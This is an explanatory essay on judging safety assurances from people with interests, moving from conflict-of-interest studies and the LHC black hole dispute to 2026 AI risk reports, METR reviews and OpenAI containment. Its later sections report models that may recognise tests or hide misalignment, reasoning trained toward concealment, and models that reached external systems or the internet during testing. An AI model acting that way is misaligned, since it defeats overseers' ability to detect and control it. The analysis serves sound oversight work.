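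Selection can be stronger inside a company, which decides whom to hire and promote. Suppose 100 equally able reviewers look at a dangerous model, and 20 would approve it while 80 would object. If half the remaining objectors leave each year and everyone else stays, after three years 20 approvers and 10 objectors will remain. The chance that a randomly chosen reviewer would approve the model has risen from 20% to 67%, though nobody has changed their mind. This can happen without the company firing anyone. Worried people may not apply, and a manager who prefers agreeable colleagues may screen them out without ever asking about risk.

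Selection can also work in the other direction. People may go into safety research because they worry about catastrophe, so a safety team might be more worried than the average researcher, and its assurance would then deserve more weight. To find out which effect is stronger, the engineer could ask why people left the safety team, whether their replacements shared their concerns, and whether anyone who objected to a launch has since been promoted.

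### Does it help to know about the interest?

The engineer already knows that her colleagues own shares, but this should help her only if she can tell how far to discount what they say. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people don't discount biased advice enough, and that disclosing a conflict of interest can make the advice worse.

Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the first experiment, which involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate. All estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was too high.

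| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the average advice by $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, so their errors grew. Cain suggests two possible reasons why advisers exaggerated more: they expected estimators to discount the advice and tried to make up for it, or they felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned.

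Everyone tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $236,000 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive and $255,000 when they did.

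Later work shows that disclosure doesn't always have this effect. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increase bias when they think the norm is to put themselves first. In other experiments, disclosure protected the people who received advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that many of those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose.

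In real life people are more often sincere. Cain cites research suggesting that conflicts of interest usually bias advice unintentionally and unconsciously, while most people imagine deliberate corruption. In his coin experiment, advisers also gave private estimates and were paid for them only if they were accurate. These estimates were about $1 higher among advisers who had a reason to exaggerate. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with some of them having begun to believe their own advice. Patients make a related mistake. Many accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that they affect their own doctor.

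Students giving anonymous advice about coins are a poor model of colleagues who have worked together for years, so we can infer little about AI companies from the dollar figures. The difficulty of discounting advice is more likely to carry over. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestion strongly influenced their answers, even when they had read that it came from someone trying to push them in that direction. If the safety team reports 2%, the engineer will probably find it hard to settle on an estimate far from 2%. Before reading the report, she could write down her own estimate and how much she would trust a favourable report.

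She may also find it awkward to act on her doubts. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments showing that disclosure of a conflict of interest lowers people's trust in advice but can also make them worry that rejecting it will look like an accusation. An engineer who asks the safety team for more evidence may seem to be questioning her friends' honesty. It might help to explain that she would ask the same of anyone with shares, including herself.

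### When a company warns about its own product

A warning from a source with a commercial interest can be much stronger evidence than its reassurance. The source in the opening example reassures people about 95% of safe projects and 60% of dangerous ones. If it warns about the rest, it gives 45 false warnings and 40 correct ones for every 1,000 projects. Its warning should raise the engineer's probability of danger from 10% to 40 ÷ 85, or about 47%, whereas its reassurance lowered it only to 6.6%.

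Sah and Feiler (2020) consider a financial adviser who earns a bonus for recommending an inferior fund but recommends the better one anyway. A client who knows about the bonus has a special reason to believe her, because the bonus can't explain her advice. Anthropic's admission in August that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones looks similar, because a company that wanted only to sell the model would have had little reason to make it.

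But a warning can also be good for business. A company that says its model could be dangerous also implies that the model is very powerful, which may attract journalists, investors and customers. A warning may also encourage regulation that hurts competitors more than the company itself. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would be a small expense for a company with revenues of $20 billion, but it could put a start-up out of business. Candour can also make later reassurances more persuasive. Cain mentions a study in which managers who issued negative earnings forecasts seemed more credible, at least for a while.

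If such benefits led the company to warn about 20% of safe projects instead of 5%, it would give 180 false warnings for every 40 correct ones. Its warning would then raise the probability of danger only to about 18%. If the commercial cost of warning was so great that the company warned about just 1% of safe projects, its warning would raise the probability to about 82%. So the strength of a company's warning as evidence depends on how rarely the company would have given it if nothing were wrong.

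The engineer can usually judge this from what the speaker loses by giving the warning. A chief executive who says in an interview that AI might one day threaten humanity loses very little, and may gain some of the benefits just described. A company that announces that its monitoring failed a particular test and then delays a launch that customers are waiting for loses money. A researcher who resigns and gives up valuable shares to criticise a launch also loses money, although she could still be mistaken or have had other reasons to leave.

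### The interests of critics

Critics have interests too. An organisation that raises money to prevent AI catastrophes would find fundraising harder if people came to believe the risk was tiny. A researcher who has predicted disaster for ten years, or one who has ridiculed such predictions, would be embarrassed to be proved wrong. A company may gain customers by calling a competitor careless. None of them has to be lying, because motivated reasoning, selective reporting and selection of staff can affect a campaign group just as they affect a company.

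Suppose a critic would warn about 90% of dangerous projects and 70% of safe ones. Her warning should raise the engineer's probability of danger only from 10% to 12.5%. But if she examined the model and said it was safe, the probability should fall to about 3.6%, lower than it would after the company's own reassurance. The table compares her with the other sources, assuming each either warns or reassures.

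| Source | Warns if safe | Warns if dangerous | Danger after reassurance | Danger after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested reviewer | 5% | 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| Company that loses by warning | 5% | 40% | 6.6% | 47% |
| Company that gains by warning | 20% | 40% | 7.7% | 18% |
| Critic who gains by warning | 70% | 90% | 3.6% | 12.5% |

The interests on each side can differ greatly in size, so they don't necessarily cancel out. A safety researcher with shares might make several years' salary from a successful launch, while few critics could expect to earn as much from one warning. Some critics could earn far more by working for the companies they criticise. A company that says a competitor's safeguards are inadequate may gain commercially, but it also invites questions about its own. It has less to gain commercially from saying that every frontier model is dangerous, including the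 ones it sells, unless it hopes for favourable regulation.

Loyalty to a group can also bias people who have no money at stake. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) objected to the common assumption that AI companies must know what they are talking about because they employ the best scientists. Another suspected that the AI safety community was prejudiced against research from traditional academia. Either the assumption or the prejudice could lead the engineer to ignore good evidence because of where it came from.

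She will often be unable to find a disinterested expert, because people who know a lot about AI safety tend to work for companies, campaign groups or research organisations with reputations to protect. She can still look for points that people with opposite interests agree on. If the company and its harshest critic both say that the model can't help anyone to make a biological weapon, she has better reason to believe it than if only one of them had said so.

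### Should she judge the argument instead?

Some scientists think this attention to motives is misguided. Holman and Bruner report the objection that science assesses facts independently of the personal qualities of whoever presents them. They also quote industry scientists who call distrust of their work "completely irrational" because they had the same training as university and government scientists, often in the same laboratories.

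The objection is right about people who can judge the argument themselves. A mathematician who has checked every step of a proof doesn't need to know who paid for it. A physicist who can follow particle physicists' safety assessment of their own collider could judge it without asking who employed them.

That objection is much weaker when someone relies on testimony. The safety team may have excellent reasons for its rating, but Goldman observes that a listener choosing between speakers can't appeal to justifications only the speakers know. She has to use what she knows, including what the speakers would probably have said if they were wrong. Their training doesn't settle that, since the heart researchers whom drug companies funded and those who lost their funding were all well trained.

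Even an expert can check only the evidence she is shown. When Lundh and colleagues applied the standard checks for bias to drug studies, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and better on blinding. Yet they still favoured the sponsors' products. Oostrom traced most of the bias in her sample to trials that companies hadn't published, which nobody could have discovered by reading the published ones more carefully. So a senior researcher at the engineer's company who finds no fault in the safety team's argument still has to trust that the team left nothing important out. On that point, the team's interests matter as much to her as to the engineer.

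## When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A safety team can be honest, disinterested and thorough and still make a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines how this possibility affects very small risk estimates. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The report can't fully allow for a flaw in that argument, because doing so would take a further argument, which could also be flawed, so the reader has to make the allowance instead.

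Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose the argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed at one in a thousand too. The first half of the sum is still about one in a billion, but the second half is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, or even zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

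One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that a safety report is flawed. Ord and his colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. But biomedical papers are only a rough guide to a safety report that dozens of specialists have read.

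The correction matters most when the original estimate is tiny. Adding one in a million to a 10% risk barely changes it. A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but a figure of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. The same reasoning should make someone who is almost certain of disaster a little less certain.

### Theory, model and calculation

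Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newton's account of gravity as the theory. Her model would then describe this asteroid's mass, position and speed, and leave out whatever she thinks doesn't matter, such as the more distant planets. Her calculations turn the model into a probability. The theory and model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. Each part has failed in the past:

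- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactive decay, which warms the planet from inside, and the true age is about 4.5 billion years.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
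- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculations are correct. Longer arguments have more steps that could contain errors. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine on Long Island that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The three physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and his colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000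 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the physicists' upper limit on the risk.

Other scientists found mistakes in the RHIC assessments. Dar and his colleagues had concluded that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that their calculations didn't support this, because a risk of two in a billion every year would add up to a 63% chance of disaster over that time.

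Physicists had argued that colliders were safe because similar collisions happen naturally all over the universe and the Earth has survived them. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone able to consider the evidence would be living on a planet that had been lucky, so the Earth's survival alone could not show that the collisions were safe. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion.

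### The black hole question

The best-documented dispute over a safety argument concerns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the European laboratory CERN collides protons. Critics feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would eventually swallow the Earth. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) traces how physicists' reasons for dismissing this fear changed over nine years.

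In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), Jaffe, Busza and colleagues compared the strength of gravity in RHIC's collisions with the strength needed to form a black hole. They took for granted that space has three dimensions, and found that gravity in the collisions was too weak by a factor of 10²². More powerful machines would come closer, but they called even approaching the necessary strength "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

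Two teams of theorists dropped that assumption in 2001. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger over very short distances. The LHC, which CERN was already building, might then make black holes, possibly as many as one per second. Nobody knew whether the extra dimensions existed, but physicists could no longer say that the machine was too weak to make black holes.

CERN therefore asked a panel for a new assessment. In 2003 the panel accepted that the LHC might make black holes but said they would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest lose it fastest. Most physicists accepted this, although nobody had observed it.

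The next year Unruh and Schützhold, in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect*, described cases in which Hawking's result would fail, depending on unknown physics at extremely high energies. They concluded that whether real black holes emit the radiation "remains an open question". Unruh's doubts were hard to ignore because he had helped establish the theory. He later said that the LHC's critics had missed his point and physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

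In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) then asked what would happen if the black holes didn't evaporate. In some versions of the extra-dimensions theory, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. In others it could grow faster, and Johnson reports that the shortest growth time they calculated with one extra dimension was 300,000 years. For the faster cases, they looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. Cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike every star and planet, would have made the same black holes there, which would have destroyed the stars long ago. Since astronomers can see old stars of this kind, Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

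Seven weeks later, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (2008) that some risk remained. He argued that under a different model, a black hole might release the energy of 12 megatons of TNT every second, and the survival of white dwarfs wouldn't rule this out. He also argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass straight through a white dwarf.

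Within three weeks, the pair replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently, which he denied. According to Johnson, they never addressed Plaga's point about smaller black holes. The two physicists whose model Plaga had borrowed later co-wrote a paper arguing that such a catastrophe was not possible at the LHC.

### Who wrote the assurances

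Johnson, a law professor, argues that physicists in this history repeatedly made confident claims and dropped them when someone found a weakness. He also criticises the choice of assessors. He says all five members of CERN's 2008 safety group came from its own theory division, although the group's report lists one at an institute in Moscow. Mangano belonged to the group, and CERN had already granted Giddings a visiting post. Johnson writes that the scandal would have been enormous if a drug company had approved its own product this way.

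The wording also grew stronger as the assurance moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano's "no risk of any significance" became "no conceivable danger" in the safety group's report, and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called that report "proof" of safety. An employee who hears an assurance from her chief executive should therefore check the wording of the original analysis.

In 2010 John Ellis, a member of the safety group, told a magazine that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", because every new worry "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument". He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid. Johnson treats the "foregone conclusion" remark as apparent confirmation that the physicists were not detached, but a mathematician might say much the same about checking another supposed proof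 that 1 equals 2. The remark still shows that Ellis did not expect a review to change his mind, and someone with that expectation may not look very hard for a flaw.

### The physicists' side

The argument Ellis had in mind is strong. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and their colleagues in the safety group calculated that cosmic rays at least as energetic as the LHC's collisions have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. That is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, and the equivalent of about a billion have taken place on the Sun.

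The group acknowledged a gap in this simple version. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two protons colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano needed the dense stars to close this gap. The group also argued that most black holes would carry an electric charge, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped even the fast ones. Its other argument was that, even without Hawking's theory, quantum mechanics implies that if ordinary particles can combine to make a black hole, it can decay back into them.

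The LHC could destroy the Earth only if its black holes were stable, lost their charge and grew quickly, yet left the dense stars unharmed. Ord and colleagues thought CERN's report should not settle the question of safety, but they praised this structure because if one argument fails, the next can still support the conclusion.

Johnson's history is less fair on this point. He says that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation, but Ellis and colleagues still expected the radiation to destroy any black hole before it reached the detector walls, and they added other arguments. The 1999 assurance is harder to defend. It lasted two years and failed because of an assumption that almost nobody would have thought to question.

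### What the safe years show

The LHC reached 8 trillion electronvolts in its first run and 13 trillion from 2015, close to the 14 trillion of its design. The Earth's survival is strong evidence against the critics' quickest scenarios, including Plaga's explosion and the chaos theorist Otto Rössler's calculation that the Earth might be destroyed a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions.

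The lack of visible harm so far is much weaker evidence against slow growth. In August 2008 Ellis told colleagues that they would know within a few weeks of switching on that the safety group had been right. Johnson replies that a black hole needing 300,000 years to become dangerous would show no sign in a few weeks, and it would show none in a few decades either. For slow growth, we still depend on the evidence from stars.

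A safe outcome is also weak evidence about whether a risk was small or tiny, just as a year without an AI catastrophe barely favours the more optimistic forecaster. It doesn't show that the safety argument was sound either, since RHIC ran without harm for five years on a flawed one. And it doesn't show that the next machine will be safe. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, worked through the astrophysics again for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

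The physicists were very probably right about the LHC, but someone who relied on the 1999 assurance because it sounded confident would have been right partly by luck.

### Johnson's test for outsiders

A judge can't check Giddings and Mangano's physics any better than the engineer can check her safety team's interpretability research. Johnson suggests that a court should instead estimate how likely the experts are to be wrong, using things that it can understand:

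- how new the underlying theory is, and how often experts have recently had to revise it;
- how many steps, assumptions and borrowed measurements the argument needs;
- whether people in the organisation can voice doubts without harming their careers;
- what the assessors stand to gain.

Applying the test to the LHC exposes some weak points. For example, Giddings and Mangano's case rested on eight white dwarfs, and they cited a single paper for the observations of five of them. The astronomers who measured those stars probably did not know that anyone would use their figures to judge the safety of the Earth.

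Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, adds that a court could compare what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent", but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that even unlikely events need attention if they could do enough harm. She could reply that physicists have tested their theories far better than bankers had tested theirs, but the comparison is still useful because she would have to give that reason.

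Johnson doesn't say whether a court should have stopped the LHC. He wants a judge to decide after questioning witnesses and reading internal documents. No lawsuit had got that far when he wrote in 2009. The engineer can't compel anyone to testify, but she may know more than a judge would about how her company treats people who raise objections.

The test has limits. Johnson is right that simple arguments leave less room for bias, but an argument can also be simple because it leaves something out. The claim that the Earth has survived cosmic rays fits in one sentence but has a gap in its reasoning. Giddings and Mangano's corrected version is long and technical, but it is a better argument. An employee should ask what each extra step is for before she counts it against the argument.

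The test is also limited because it can suggest how likely a flaw is but not how dangerous the project would be if there were one, and the formula needs both. Johnson takes error rates of one in ten and one in 100 from published science and suggests that the chance of a mistaken assessment mostly determines the upper limit on the LHC's risk. The actual risk could be far below that limit, because a mistake about white dwarfs wouldn't make black holes stable. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what number to use for the risk if the argument fails.

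### Correcting an AI assurance

Suppose the engineer's safety team puts the next AI model's catastrophic risk at 0.1%. The team's theory might be that an AI model which can't deceive its testers on simple tasks can't do so on hard ones. The team's model, in Ord's sense, is a test environment meant to resemble the company's real systems, and its calculations include the scripts that score the tests. If the engineer thinks the theory, model and calculations are 97%, 95% and 98% likely to be good enough, the chance that all three are is about 90%, which leaves about a 10% chance of a flaw.

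She also needs the risk if the argument is flawed. She can estimate it by asking how dangerous she would think the model was if the team had offered no argument at all. Suppose she says 5%. Then

P(X) = 0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%,

or about 0.6%, six times the team's figure. About 85% of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. All these numbers are assumptions, and the 5% is the shakiest. For colliders, billions of years of cosmic rays give people a reason to keep the corresponding figure low. Nothing in nature has been running frontier AI models, and the safe use of earlier models is only a partial substitute because the next one is supposed to be more capable.

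The table shows what would help her most. It keeps the risk at 5% if no argument holds.

| What changes | Risk if an argument holds | Chance that none holds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 10% | 0.59% |
| The team halves its own estimate | 0.05% | 10% | 0.55% |
| Outside checks halve the chance of a flaw | 0.1% | 5% | 0.35% |
| The team adds an independent argument that is just as good | 0.1% | 1% | 0.15% |

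Having people look for mistakes in the argument is very useful here, and making the tests more precise would add little. Before correcting the 0.1%, the engineer should ask whether the team has already allowed for such mistakes, so that she doesn't count them twice.

### Does this condemn everything?

A critic could say the formula would forbid every activity, since no argument is certain to be sound. Physicists made a similar complaint about their own critics. Dar and his colleagues wrote that someone can always invent an "ad hoc" hypothesis to defeat a safety argument. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked that there was a minuscule chance the LHC would make dragons that might eat us. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that no limit on the risk is possible if people may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

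Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of any way that it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils and dragons, but it works less well for the LHC, because physicists had published theories in which the machine made black holes. It doesn't work for AI, because many experts have described in detail how a catastrophe might happen. Stopping a project can be dangerous too, but the engineer would have to compare those dangers with the dangers of continuing rather than assume that they were equal.

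Ord and his colleagues also consider the possibility that their own method is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should accept a report's risk estimate of one in a billion. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is one in a million, the overall risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

Their most useful reply is that independent arguments can shrink the correction until it matters little. In the table, a second argument cut the overall risk from 0.59% to 0.15%. A third of the same quality would cut it to about 0.105%, barely above the team's original estimate. So applying the formula doesn't rule out every activity, although people whose project could plausibly cause a disaster have to do more to show that it is safe. How low the risk must be depends on what is at stake.

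However, a second argument helps much less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the team's two arguments has a 10% chance of a flaw. Both assume that the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and there is a 5% chance that it can. The chance that both arguments fail is then just over 5%, instead of the 1% it would be if their flaws were independent, and the overall risk is about 0.36% instead of 0.15%. The engineer may not be able to judge either argument, but she can ask the team which single mistake would defeat both.

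## What AI companies' safety assurances rest on

Before the engineer can ask which single mistake would defeat her safety team's arguments, she has to find the arguments. By late 2026 AI companies were giving employees and the public four main kinds of document:

- **A system card** accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it and what the tests found.
- **A safety framework** is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that such policies set conditions for halting development, and that companies may revise them.
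- **A risk report** argues for a rating of the danger from a company's models over some period. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers February to July, runs to 186 pages.
- **A safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to older safety-critical industries.

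Because a framework is mostly a promise and a system card is mostly a set of observations, the engineer needs a risk report or a safety case if she wants to know how likely a disaster is and why. Some of these documents now also serve a legal purpose, and a company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a voluntary promise. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice.

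### The argument behind "low"

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. It supported the rating with eight claims, which come down to roughly this:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without the company noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
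3. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
4. Unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations is unlikely to do much harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.
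8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The argument is weakest at claim 6, which concerns the worst case, a model with bad goals in every situation. Anthropic gives its safeguards only modest odds of coping with such a model, so the rating depends heavily on claims 1 and 3.

Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, its examination of the training it actually used, and its tests of the finished models. It presents each as showing at most that hidden misalignment is "unlikely", and two as showing only that it is "somewhat unlikely", but argues that together they make it "very unlikely". Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but not if a single mistake would defeat several of them. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would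 have noticed misalignment in them, and the tests of the new models depend on much the same ability to detect it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes.

Anthropic also disclosed things that weaken its own case. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, highlights several. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals its plans. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and let some agents work unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

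Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons after discovering that some of its filters had been missing for eleven months. The company had set the earlier rating without knowing about the gap. No catastrophe followed, but part of its stated reason for expecting none was false.

### A true conclusion with weak support

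In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

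A zoo that has too low a fence and has never studied its lion cub's temper could still truthfully tell visitors that the cub is no danger to them. The claim is true because the cub is small, and it will become false as the cub grows, even if the zoo changes nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a rating of this kind could expire. Say there is a 2% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The remaining factor is the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe.

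| Model | Chance it could succeed if nothing stopped it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2% | 0.016% |
| Next | 20% | 0.16% |
| The one after | 80% | 0.64% |

The overall risk rises fortyfold even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. In practice they might well get worse, because a more capable model would be better at passing tests and avoiding monitors.

The reviewers' doubt about Anthropic's methods matters just as much to someone relying on the rating. If those methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk was low and 70% of the time when it was higher, a "low" rating should multiply the engineer's odds that the risk is low by only about 1.4.

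METR had reached a similar conclusion before. In its review of the February report, it accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would likely have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

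In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a finding that an engineer who read only the ratings would have missed.

So she can believe the July rating, and METR's agreement gives her some additional reason to. But she shouldn't extend the rating to a model trained in November. For that model, she needs to know whether its capabilities are still limited in the ways that mattered in July and, if not, what the safety argument relies on instead.

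### OpenAI's reliance on containment

OpenAI had to address the same problem with its own models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company announced tighter controls in August 2026 because an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for success, and began to rewrite its safety framework. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

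OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, reported that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

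These measures would help even if OpenAI were wrong about a model's goals, so they usefully supplement the kind of argument Anthropic gave. But the 35 seconds start only when someone orders the shutdown. If a model did something harmful on Monday and nobody noticed until Friday, a faster shutdown would make no difference. The engineer should therefore ask how often the monitors catch the escapes that testers stage, and how long they take.

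Containment also protects people less as a model moves through the stages, because a model has to leave its sealed research environment to be of much use to customers. For a released model, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, monitoring and protection against misuse, so a strong argument about the first stage doesn't carry over to the third.

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and unexpected behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Since the company can't yet meet that standard, an engineer who is told "we have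 a safety case" shouldn't assume it is as rigorous as an airliner's.

### Who chooses, pays and informs the reviewers

The factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, and most of the factories that broke the pollution limit passed. METR's position is better in one respect, because it is a nonprofit that relies on donations and has said it doesn't take payment for its evaluations. But Anthropic decides what METR sees, and the terms have varied between reviews.

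| METR's work in 2026 | What Anthropic let METR see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment risk | The internal version of the risk report | It could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| November work on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | It could redact non-public information |
| Team working inside Anthropic | Nearly everything the company's own risk team can use | It has no veto over the team's risk analysis |

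A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the published reviews and can't tell whether a favourable one is typical. Jurkovic and colleagues partly addressed this worry by reporting that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed before publication. They described their review as relatively lightweight. It drew only on Anthropic's own report, so it is a second opinion on the same evidence.

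METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, since faster competitors could increase the danger. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But outsiders can't check how METR reached those conclusions from the evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

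The METR team inside Anthropic has the best terms. Its six members have company hardware, desks and almost the same access as the company's risk assessors, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people she had lived with or dated.

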